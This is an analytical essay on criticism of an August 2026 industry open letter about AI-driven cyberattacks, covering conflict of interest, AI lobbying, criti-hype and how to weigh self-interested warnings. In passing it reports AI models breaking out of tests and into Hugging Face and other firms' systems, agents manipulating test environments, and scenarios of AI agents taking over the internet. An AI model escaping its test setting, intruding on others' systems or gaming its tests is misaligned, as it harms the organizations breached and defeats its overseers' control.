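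On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays the report and adds that the decision may slip into January. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As of 6 December the Commission was still "assessing" the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

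### Why did Hugging Face sign?

Hugging Face doesn't seem to have published its reasons for signing. Its earlier statements suggest it signed partly because it wants defenders to have better access to AI.

When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The company said it wasn't arguing against safety measures, but it advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. The letter's request for "responsible model access" directly addresses this problem. OpenAI had added Hugging Face to its trusted access program before the letter came out.

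Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had also called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Four days later, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI for the details of the hack, so that others in the industry could study them, and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses. The letter doesn't ask AI companies to publish such details.

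## The charge of conflict of interest

Several critics thought the signatories had too much to gain from the letter for readers to take it at face value. They made three different accusations, and the evidence isn't equally good for all of them:

- The signatories sell the protection that they tell everyone to get.
- AI companies fight regulation and then ask governments for help.
- AI companies raised the alarm only after their own products had made the danger obvious.

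### Selling the remedy

Washenko (2026) wrote one of the harshest reviews, *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*, for the technology site Engadget on the day the letter came out. Washenko said that the AI companies' attempt to act responsibly now "feels half-baked and disingenuous", and that the letter reads like a "somber, fear-mongering commercial" for AI-powered protection.

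Gallagher of Viakoo similarly told SiliconANGLE that a developer invites a cynical reading when it releases more capable models while warning of disaster within months. Gallagher said this was "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers."

In CPO Magazine's *“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*, Donald McFarlane, who sits on the advisory board of the security firm Xcape, saw a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in the proposal.

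Two passages in OpenAI's published text support McFarlane. The signatories want governments to pay for cyber defense and to supply defensive AI "through trusted security providers and partners". Many signatories are security providers, so some of this money would probably go to them. The signatories' advice to use both cheaper and frontier AI models is also advice to buy from the AI companies that signed.

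OpenAI already has a security product, Daybreak, and Anthropic offers its Mythos models to vetted defenders through Project Glasswing. Google and Microsoft both have large security businesses. Security is the main business of roughly a third of the 128 organizations on OpenAI's August list, and SiliconANGLE noted that most of the vendors on it already sell AI security products. Some of these interests are linked. For example, OpenAI presumably earns more when Palo Alto Networks sells more of the service that runs on OpenAI's models.

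The conflict of interest is therefore real, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad. Readers can check the advice against recommendations from people with no AI to sell. The US agencies that warned about attacks on Siemens controllers recommended conventional measures. McFarlane wants basics of that kind funded before the public pays for any AI. These include disconnected controllers, divided networks, backups and a named person responsible for each system's security.

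The signatories also recommend much of this, and most of what they ask of organizations doesn't require an AI product. Washenko grants that the suggestions include "solid, common sense moves that are worth taking".

The sellers' interest shows more in what the signatories emphasize. They never mention backups, which are among the best protections a small hospital can have against ransomware. In their closing appeal, they ask leaders first to give defenders AI and second to fix the most dangerous weaknesses. McFarlane would reverse the order. A water utility that can afford only one project this year would probably do better to follow McFarlane, since disconnecting an exposed controller protects it against attackers whether or not they use AI.

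But not every recommendation to use AI is a sales pitch. The British government, which has no product to sell, is also paying for AI-based defense. Calif signed the letter and had an interest in the result of its PHP audit, but the flaws it found were real.

OpenAI's $1 billion program is harder to interpret. Companies don't usually profit from alarm by giving a product away, and many of the utilities the program is meant for could never have paid full price. But free trials are a common way to win customers. A utility that has built its security work around Daybreak may have to start paying or give it up when the subsidy ends. OpenAI could ease much of this suspicion by publishing what these organizations will pay afterwards.

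### Who fits the arsonist comparison?

Gallagher's comparison has two parts, starting fires and selling extinguishers. OpenAI fits the comparison best. It released GPT-6 Astra and announced its $1 billion program for defenders on the same day, less than two months after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic fits fairly well, since its models also broke into other organizations' systems. Google and Microsoft build advanced AI and sell security, but neither was among the three developers that disclosed break-ins by their models that summer.

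Most of the other signatories don't build frontier models, so they can't fairly be accused of creating the danger, but some of them still profit from it. CrowdStrike and Sophos sell security products and benefit when people worry about attacks. Citi, General Motors and Uber mostly buy security, so they would be paying for the remedy. Their signatures are some evidence that the warning is more than marketing, but the evidence is weak because they gave up nothing by signing. Fear of attacks helps insurers such as Zurich sell cyber insurance, but they also have to pay when attacks succeed.

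The comparison is also unfair about intent. An arsonist wants the fire, whereas AI companies build models for many uses, and their models' skill at hacking comes partly from skill at programming. OpenAI can reply that attackers would get capable models from other developers anyway. Brockman's argument for the defenders' window depends on that claim.

That reply is a little awkward for OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that in July OpenAI and Google signed a different open letter, in support of open-weight models, the kind of model that Brockman describes as closing the window. The two positions are compatible if open models help defenders more than attackers, and Hugging Face did need one to analyze the July attack. But the signatories of the August letter don't make that argument.

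Jake Williams of IANS Research, a firm that advises security teams, thought the AI companies were protecting their reputations. In CPO Magazine, Williams described the letter as an attempt to move the story from "we screwed up" to "there's nothing that can be done". It is plausible that the companies wanted to draw attention away from their own mistakes, since the signatories leave out their own models' break-ins. But the signatories don't claim that nothing can be done, and Gallagher's complaint that they are too optimistic is closer to what they wrote.

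### Critics who also sell security

Some of the critics have commercial interests of their own:

- **Gallagher** works for Viakoo, which sells remediation.
- **McFarlane** advises Xcape, and some of the basic work McFarlane recommends is work that organizations often hire security firms to do.
- **John Strand** owns Black Hills Information Security, which companies pay to test their defenses.
- **Williams** teaches for IANS Research, which sells advice. It doesn't gain in any obvious way from people ignoring the letter.

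Strand's argument seems to go against his own interest. He asked why large security companies don't give away threat intelligence or provide some services free to towns that can't afford them, which would leave less paid work for firms like his. He also thought the letter's most useful request was for companies to share more of what they know about attacks, such as the traces intruders leave behind.

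Neither Washenko, a journalist, nor Public Citizen, the nonprofit that made the political charge, sells security products. But Public Citizen campaigns against corporate political spending, so it was unlikely to welcome a letter from large technology companies.

### Fighting regulation and asking for help

JB Branch, who directs Public Citizen's work on federal AI policy, wrote in the group's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* that technology companies can't "fight tooth and nail against meaningful regulation, and then cry for help". Branch argued that a threat serious enough to require urgent government action also requires binding rules and independent oversight for the companies that created it.

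The letter gives Branch a good starting point, because the signatories ask governments for a lot of help but not for any law that would bind AI companies. They could easily have asked for one, such as a legal duty to report incidents, which would fit their request for better monitoring.

Branch's statement doesn't name any bills or sums of money. It treats the companies as a single group, although their records on regulation differ widely, and it includes Meta, which wasn't on the August list of signatories.

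The charge fits **OpenAI** best, mainly because of Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are US political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and the company's investors. *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the super PAC planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to fill Congress with supporters of lighter regulation. The summary of *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes AI super PACs as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

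Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of the main people making the case for urgent action on cyber defense, also helped pay for a campaign against stricter AI laws.

Brockman's donations aren't OpenAI's policy, although Mowshowitz argues that for practical purposes the super PAC represents OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. People inside OpenAI also disagree with one another. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman had withdrawn a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt at the company. At least one OpenAI researcher was giving money to the other side.

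The company's own positions have moved toward regulation, though not in a straight line:

- **March 2025:** OpenAI asked the White House for federal rules that would override state AI laws, which is known as preemption.
- **April 2026:** It backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, to limit when people can sue AI developers over very large harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly.
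- **June 2026:** It proposed a federal framework for frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out preemption far more fully than the tests and thresholds that the rest of the plan needs. The evaluator in the plan also couldn't stop a company from releasing a model.
- **July 2026:** Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, spoke well of safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Chris Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs. Later that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in Washington that he was open to mandatory testing before release but that the "right version matters a lot".
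- **9 September 2026:** Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to go on supporting state bills until Congress acts.

The Illinois bill is probably the most awkward issue for OpenAI. OpenAI supported limits on developers' liability for harm on the scale of $1 billion in damage, which a cyberattack on a power grid could cause. About four months later, it warned that such infrastructure was at risk. By September its position was much closer to what Branch wants, but that was almost two weeks after the letter.

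The charge fits Anthropic poorly. The company has given $40 million, in two equal donations, to Public First Action, a nonprofit that promotes AI safeguards. When it explained the first donation, it called for "real transparency" from the developers of the most powerful models. It made the second in July, five weeks before the letter, and Anthropic (2026) says neither may be used to influence an election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to Public First, the related super PAC network set up to oppose Leading the Future.

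Anthropic also supported a major state safety bill, California's SB 53, in 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal goes further than OpenAI's, because it would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests. A company can have selfish reasons for wanting rules, particularly if it could meet them more easily than its competitors. That would be a different criticism from Branch's, which is that the companies fight regulation.

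**Google and Microsoft** fit the charge to some extent, mostly because of what they did in 2025. In March 2025 Google, like OpenAI, asked the White House for federal preemption of state laws on frontier AI. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were urging the Senate to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. In July 2026 Microsoft joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members promise to build and share open tools, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The alliance is voluntary, so Microsoft's membership is little evidence of which laws it would accept.

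| Company | Position on AI rules | Political money | How well Branch's charge fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption and limits on liability, then mandatory national rules | Its president and investors funded Leading the Future | Well up to the summer of 2026, less well since September |
| Anthropic | Safety laws, including government power to block releases | $40 million to Public First Action, not for elections | Poorly |
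| Google | Preemption in 2025 | Unclear | Partly |
| Microsoft | Reported lobbying against state laws in 2025, voluntary tools in 2026 | Unclear | Partly |

The charge doesn't really apply to the carmaker, the banks or most of the small security companies on the list.

### What counts as fighting regulation?

OpenAI and Branch could both be describing OpenAI's lobbying accurately. Suppose a state requires AI companies to report serious incidents within three days, and Congress then passes a law that requires reports within 30 days and cancels the state's rule. A company that supported the federal law could truthfully say it had asked for mandatory regulation, and a critic could just as truthfully say it had weakened the rules.

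The FRONTIER Act is an example of this difficulty. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also replace differing state rules with national standards.

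The bill would be stricter than having no law. Before he had read the whole bill, Mowshowitz called it "a real attempt" but objected that it would permanently override state laws while leaving enforcement to one official in the Commerce Department. If that official did nothing, the states couldn't step in.

It isn't clear where each company stands on the act. Altman said during his visit to Washington that he wasn't there to talk about specific bills. Capitol Releases quoted a supporter from an advocacy group, Secure AI Now. In early September the bill was still in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

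The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, might be a better test. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and Mowshowitz notes that it contains no preemption clause. A company that dislikes only the patchwork of state laws would have less reason to oppose it.

### How much did AI companies spend on politics?

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the November elections. The donors it names include OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman and Brockman.

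The $180 million combines money from both sides of the regulation debate. If it includes both of Anthropic's donations, at least a fifth of it went to a group that wants stricter rules. A combined total makes sense for Campaign Legal Center, which is worried about big donors of every kind, but it does little to support Branch's accusation.

Sledge calculated that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections. Of this, $21.3 million was spent supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York congressional district. Bores had sponsored New York's AI safety law as a state legislator. A lawmaker elsewhere who saw that much money spent on one race might well hesitate to write a similar bill, whoever won.

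Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the networks spent much less on contested races in the general election, and that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Leading the Future gives a more cooperative account of its aims. It told Curi that AI regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. It had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

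### Was the warning too late?

Washenko wrote that the warnings should have come before AI agents showed they could manipulate their test environments and before anyone used public chatbots to hack governments. The article compares the letter with a July appeal by AI company employees for regulation and calls both "too little too late".

But the companies had been giving warnings for some time:

- **February 2024:** Microsoft and OpenAI described how hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using language models.
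- **November 2025:** Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. Google described malware that consulted language models while it was running.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, and Microsoft published its report on attackers' use of AI. OpenAI expanded its own program for vetted defenders with a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).
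- **By late April 2026:** OpenAI had a cybersecurity action plan that described "a rapidly changing cyber threat environment".

The first two parts of OpenAI's plan, "democratizing cyber defense" and coordination between government and industry, roughly match the letter's second and third principles. OpenAI had therefore made much of the same argument about three months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

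The timing charge is the weakest of the three if it means that the companies had kept quiet. Williams complained of the opposite, a "seemingly unending reiteration of warnings", which fits the record better. A more reasonable version of Washenko's point is that the companies kept releasing stronger models after each warning and waited until August to make a joint appeal to everyone, including hospital managers, most of whom don't read OpenAI's action plans.

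An earlier appeal would have helped some organizations, though perhaps not much. If the letter had come out in late April, a plant that stops for maintenance every 90 days would have had one or two more chances to install patches before the end of August.

The list of warnings also somewhat strengthens the commercial charge. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic each combined the warning with a program that gave potential customers access to its own models. This may have been the responsible way to release a dangerous tool, since vetted defenders got it before the public did. But it means that readers have rarely heard either company describe the danger without also hearing about a product.

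## The wider debate over AI developers warning about their own systems

On 8 September, less than two weeks after the letter came out, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several people still working at AI companies publicly agreed. Critics of the letter had asked why anyone should trust AI companies that warn about AI. In the argument that followed the resignation, the same question applied to a claim that was far more serious and much harder to check.

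### How the argument grew

In late July, a month before the letter, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about what might happen once AI does AI research. (Engadget's review of the letter compared it with this statement.) Their worry goes roughly like this:

- AI models take over more of the work of building better AI models.
- Each generation then helps to build the next one faster.
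- The models' abilities grow faster than people can learn to understand or control them.
- No company or country slows down alone, because its rivals would overtake it.

There is decent evidence for the first step. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The third step is a prediction, which the signatories call "a real risk".

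The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thinks this effort means designing a treaty that both the US and China would want to sign, talking to China about it, and building technology to check that neither side cheats.

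The list of signatories grew from 1,134 on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, to 1,224 a day later, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Thezvi calls it an employee letter, but the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

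Alexander mentioned a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the statement and used outside groups as figureheads, and gave it about a 30% chance. Sam Altman then told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported. This makes the theory slightly more likely, though helping with the wording is much less than organizing the statement.

Then came September:

- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives".
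- **The same night:** Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- **12 September:** Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for a slowdown in frontier AI.
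- **The same weekend:** Altman wrote that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for laws.
- **Later reaction:** President Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. That figure is probably the number of views, which would count some people more than once.

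Coxon's argument was more careful than most summaries of it. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure they are under, but didn't call it fake. He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision on their own.

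The company leaders called for slower AI development, which many people described somewhat inaccurately as a pause. Altman wrote that pacing doesn't mean stopping, only that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be." *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes three steps in Amodei's proposal: AI companies would bring in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to get authoritarian ones to join in.

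This was a real change from August, because Amodei was asking for limits on Anthropic's own work.

### Cyber warnings and extinction warnings

The AP explainer published by ABC7 New York as *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) distinguishes catastrophe scenarios in which people lose control of a very capable AI from those in which criminals or hostile states misuse one. The letter is almost entirely about misuse, on a much smaller scale than the end of civilization, whereas the September warnings are mostly about loss of control.

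| Warning | What could happen | When | What its authors want |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter, 27 August | AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread and sophisticated | Within months | Stronger defenses |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | AI development outruns people's ability to control it | No date | Tools that would allow a slowdown |
| Coxon, 8 September | AI kills everyone | By 2030 or so | A pause |
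| Amodei, 12 September | A swarm of AI agents takes over the internet | In 6 to 12 months, without more work on safeguards | Slower development, outside evaluators and common limits |

People can check warnings about cyberattacks by counting the attacks, which happen every day, and looking for a change. Any estimate of the probability of human extinction depends on an argument about what future systems will be like, because there is no past case to study.

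The letter's forecast is vague, but by late 2027 there should be some figures to compare it with. Hubinger's estimate is nearly impossible to check, because even someone who believed in a 10% risk would give humanity a 90% chance of being alive and well in 2036. This doesn't make the estimate worthless, but readers can't use his track record to decide whether to trust it.

Amodei's warning about the internet is somewhere in between. It has a date, roughly March to September 2027, and concerns hacking, but the danger it describes comes from the agents themselves rather than from criminals using them. The July break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are relevant evidence, though a few accidents during tests are far less serious than a takeover of the internet.

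People who treat all these warnings as one may ignore good advice about old passwords because they find extinction far-fetched. Others may take the figures on faster attacks as evidence for a 10% chance of extinction, which those figures hardly support.

Jennifer O'Connell's *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner* (The Irish Times, 6 December 2026) mixes security warnings with warnings about existential risk from AI. According to a photo caption, the latest "doomsday klaxon" was a call by technology companies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Switching to it may be urgent, but it's a security upgrade and has very little to do with whether AI kills everyone.

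### Criti-hype

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay that faulted critics of technology companies. He thought many of them took the industry's inflated claims at face value and presented them as dangers. For example, a critic who warns that an app can control its users' minds has accepted the company's sales pitch about how well its advertising works.

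By 2026 people were applying the word to the companies. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, defines criti-hype as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. The argument has three parts:

1. If a product could wipe out humanity, it must be extraordinarily powerful.
2. Journalists repeat the warning, which gives the company publicity it would otherwise have to buy.
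3. Investors and customers conclude that the product is worth a great deal.

In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), published in the online magazine Zeteo, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx argues that stories of escaping agents and collapsing civilizations attract press coverage and impress investors, while the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat. Mark O'Connell, in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), also thinks that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype and help the industry raise money.

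Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the most careful version of this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He thinks a warning about a real risk can still work as advertising, whether or not the person giving it intends that. As he puts it, an AI that can end civilization can surely deal with your work emails. He also notes how similar the 2026 warnings are to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI after that letter.

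This argument is stronger than the accusation of cynicism because Coxon's sincerity doesn't rebut it. But it holds only if fear of extinction makes people more willing to buy or invest. The order of events since 2023 is weak evidence for this, because the models also improved greatly in those years, which would have attracted money anyway.

Serazio's own research counts against the claim a little. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The commercials apparently show people doing things like organizing book clubs. If danger sold AI to ordinary customers, some company would presumably have tried it in a commercial. Investors may be different, since they are paying for what the technology could become.

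Jones overstates his case in places. He writes that there is no evidence of AI improving itself, but Anthropic's disclosure about its code is some evidence that the process has begun, even if people still direct it. He also writes that none of the industry's warnings, including loss of control, have come true. But by then OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a test and into another company, which was a loss of control, though a small one in which nobody died.

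Jones's best point is that constant alarm makes new warnings hard for everyone else to judge. He says that when a new catastrophe appears in the news, he can no longer tell whether it's serious or whether a company is about to sell shares. He accepts that AI attacks on critical infrastructure are a serious risk. If he's right about the effect of constant alarm, the extinction warnings could make it harder for people to take the letter's more ordinary warning seriously.

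### Is there a project to stop?

Jennifer O'Connell complains, according to her column's summary line, that the people giving these warnings never seem able to name a project or company to shut down, or a person to punish.

This is not true of everyone. Coxon named OpenAI and Anthropic, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But the objection is strong against the company leaders. Amodei could name a planned training run at Anthropic and offer to cancel it. *Pacing the Frontier* and the letter don't name a project either.

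The companies usually reply that the danger comes from the race, so stopping one project would achieve little. Alexander, who would like a global slowdown, estimates that removing any single company would slow progress by less than 10%. Its researchers would move to a competitor, and other customers would use its data centers. The company would also lose its influence over policy.

That reply is plausible but very convenient for the companies, because each of them can give the same reason for continuing and no outsider can test whether it would stop if the others did. In 2026 protesters led by Michael Trazzi marched on AI companies' offices to demand a formal promise that they "will pause if everyone else does". According to Astral Codex Ten, some chief executives had informally said something close to this but never followed up. A formal promise would largely answer O'Connell, since people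 would know what the company had agreed to stop and under what conditions.

### What the companies stood to gain

On 27 September the AP published an analysis of the companies' motives, which appeared as ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Garance Burke, the reporter, talked to experts, analysts and people who used to evaluate models for the government. The main possible gains were:

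- **Money.** Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed fresh capital. A reputation for caution could help.
- **Politics.** The US midterm elections were a few weeks away, and the companies had political goals.
- **Rules.** With few laws in place, the companies had a chance to set the terms of their own safety checks.
- **A change of subject.** Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that exist now, such as the use of AI to kill people in war.

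In short replies, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

The financial motive is complicated. Investors in a company like this are paying for fast growth, and its chief executive had just asked for slower progress. But a slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to keep current leaders such as OpenAI and Anthropic in front, which investors might welcome.

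Warnings can also help or hurt a company politically. Voters who worry about AI may like a company that shares their concern. But Trump had dismissed the whole subject, and a company that annoys the White House can lose a lot. Alexander thought politics like this might explain why Altman hadn't signed *Pacing the Frontier* even though OpenAI's official account endorsed it.

The motive about rules seems the strongest. Companies would take Amodei's first two steps themselves, and OpenAI argued for independent auditors if the government won't regulate. Whoever chooses the auditors and decides what they can see has much of the power. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in already had this problem, because OpenAI set its dates.

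Trump dismissed the extinction warnings because he thinks they help China by slowing American companies down, while Marx dismissed them because he thinks they help those companies make money. The warnings could do some of both, but the more they slow the companies down, the less useful they are for making money.

### Danger that doesn't depend on who describes it

Soares (2026) takes the warnings at face value in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, published in Zeteo the day before Marx's essay. Nate Soares runs the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current methods, everyone will most likely die. He says the weaker view that rushing to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction has become mainstream among AI researchers.

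Soares doesn't sell AI and is critical of the companies that do. According to Alexander, Soares called *Pacing the Frontier* too little, too late when it came out. He has his own stake in the debate, since he has a book to sell and his organization exists because of this risk, but that stake has nothing to do with making OpenAI's products look good.

The fear is also much older than the companies. The AP's explainer mentions that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control, and that Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later. Neither man was selling shares in an AI company, so the idea didn't start as marketing, although a company can still use it that way.

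A company's motives don't make its claims false, but they matter more when people have to take its word for something. If it publishes the records of a break-in, other people can examine them, and its motives hardly matter. Readers mostly have to take Hubinger's 10% estimate on trust, because he has seen research that outsiders haven't and didn't show how he got the number.

Soares's side therefore still needs arguments that don't depend on what the companies say. The companies' fear, even if sincere, is not enough on its own, because people inside an industry can share a mistaken belief, particularly if those who find the belief silly don't apply for jobs there.

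### Weighing an interested party's warning

The standard way to work out how far a warning should change someone's mind uses three probabilities: how likely the danger seemed beforehand, how likely the warning would be if the danger were real, and how likely the warning would be if it weren't.

Take 1,000 situations in which a danger seems 30% likely, so it is real in 300 of them. Suppose a company would give a warning in 90% of the real cases. It also gains from alarm, so it would give one in 60% of the others:

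- Real danger and a warning: 90% of 300, which is 270.
- No danger and a warning: 60% of 700, which is 420.
- Share of warnings that are correct: 270 out of 690, or about 39%.

The warning raises belief in the danger from 30% to 39%. If the source gained nothing from alarm and gave a false warning in only 10% of the cases without danger, there would be 70 false warnings. Then 270 of the 340 warnings would be true, so a warning would raise belief to about 79%.

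The company and a disinterested source are equally good at noticing a real danger, and differ only in how often they would raise the alarm when there is none. The company's warning should therefore count for something, but not much. It would be worth nothing only if the company were just as likely to give it when there was no danger as when there was.

The starting point also matters a lot:

| Belief before the warning | After an interested party's warning | After a disinterested party's warning |
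|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 30% | 39% | 79% |
| 60% | 69% | 93% |

This helps explain why the same company can be fairly persuasive about cyberattacks but unpersuasive about extinction. Most people already expect more cyberattacks, but someone who initially puts the chance of extinction at 1% should barely change that estimate because of a statement from Anthropic.

A long list of names can also mislead. If one company's warning raises belief from 30% to 39%, ten independent warnings of the same strength should raise it to about 96%. But companies that share a motive, read the same reports and sign the same text aren't independent. If they only copy one another, belief should stay at 39% however many sign. This applies to the letter's 150 organizations and to the 1,224 names on *Pacing the Frontier*, though some signatories of each presumably had evidence of their own.

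The critics assume that companies would often give false warnings, but how often is the hardest number to estimate. Most industries play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did for decades, and Coxon claimed that AI executives do too. In the post denying that the fear was a marketing stunt, he wrote that many of them choose their words "in the press to sound sensible" and are more frightened in private. If he's right, false warnings are rarer than the critics think, and a public warning should be treated as stronger evidence of danger.

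### What makes a warning costly

A company's warning is more convincing if the company also makes a sacrifice it would make only if it believed the warning. Suppose a company would stop a big training run in half of the cases where the danger is real and in a tenth of the others. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance that the danger was real should raise that to about 68% after seeing the company stop, even though the company often fails to stop when it should.

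Paused training is probably the best example from 2026. Alexander thought OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in was evidence against the marketing theory, because a company wouldn't invent an incident that disrupted its own product cycle. He added that he'd "eat crow" if OpenAI turned out to have needed to stop for technical reasons anyway. The later pause that OpenAI mentioned to the AP is similar evidence. Neither pause lasted long enough to stop the company from releasing new models that autumn.

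Anthropic's decision in April to hold back its Mythos model is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave up sales to the public for a while, but it also let large companies try the model first, and news of a model too dangerous to release is very good publicity. Someone who accepts the criti-hype argument would expect a company to do roughly this.

Disclosing failures can also bring official scrutiny, as the letters and inquiries after the July incidents show. OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence of candor because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and somebody might have traced it to OpenAI. Anthropic had more choice, since its models' break-ins would probably have stayed secret if it had said nothing.

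A company gives something up by supporting binding rules only if the rules would hurt it. Jones mentions the suspicion that companies want rules because compliance is expensive and keeps smaller rivals out. One way to test that suspicion is to look for a measure in the proposal that the company would hate to see used. Anthropic's June proposal to let the government block a release is a good candidate, since Anthropic's own model could be the first one blocked. Companies give up very little when they call for "safety standards" that they write themselves.

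Alexander also suggests that a company could publicly promise to slow down if its competitors do. US law restricts agreements between competitors, so the company would have to accept the risk of an antitrust lawsuit. It could also pay a team to figure out how a coordinated slowdown would work.

Individuals can make sacrifices as well. Coxon gave up a job and a career. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that the fear wasn't "galaxy brained marketing". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected posts by nine AI researchers and executives, asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so once Anthropic went public. That's a bit harsh, since nobody had offered Thomas the trade, but unlike Coxon, he hadn't given anything up.

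By this standard the letter was a weak signal, since signing was free. OpenAI's $1 billion program a week later was a stronger one, even if most of it is credit.

### Distrusting the companies and regulating the danger

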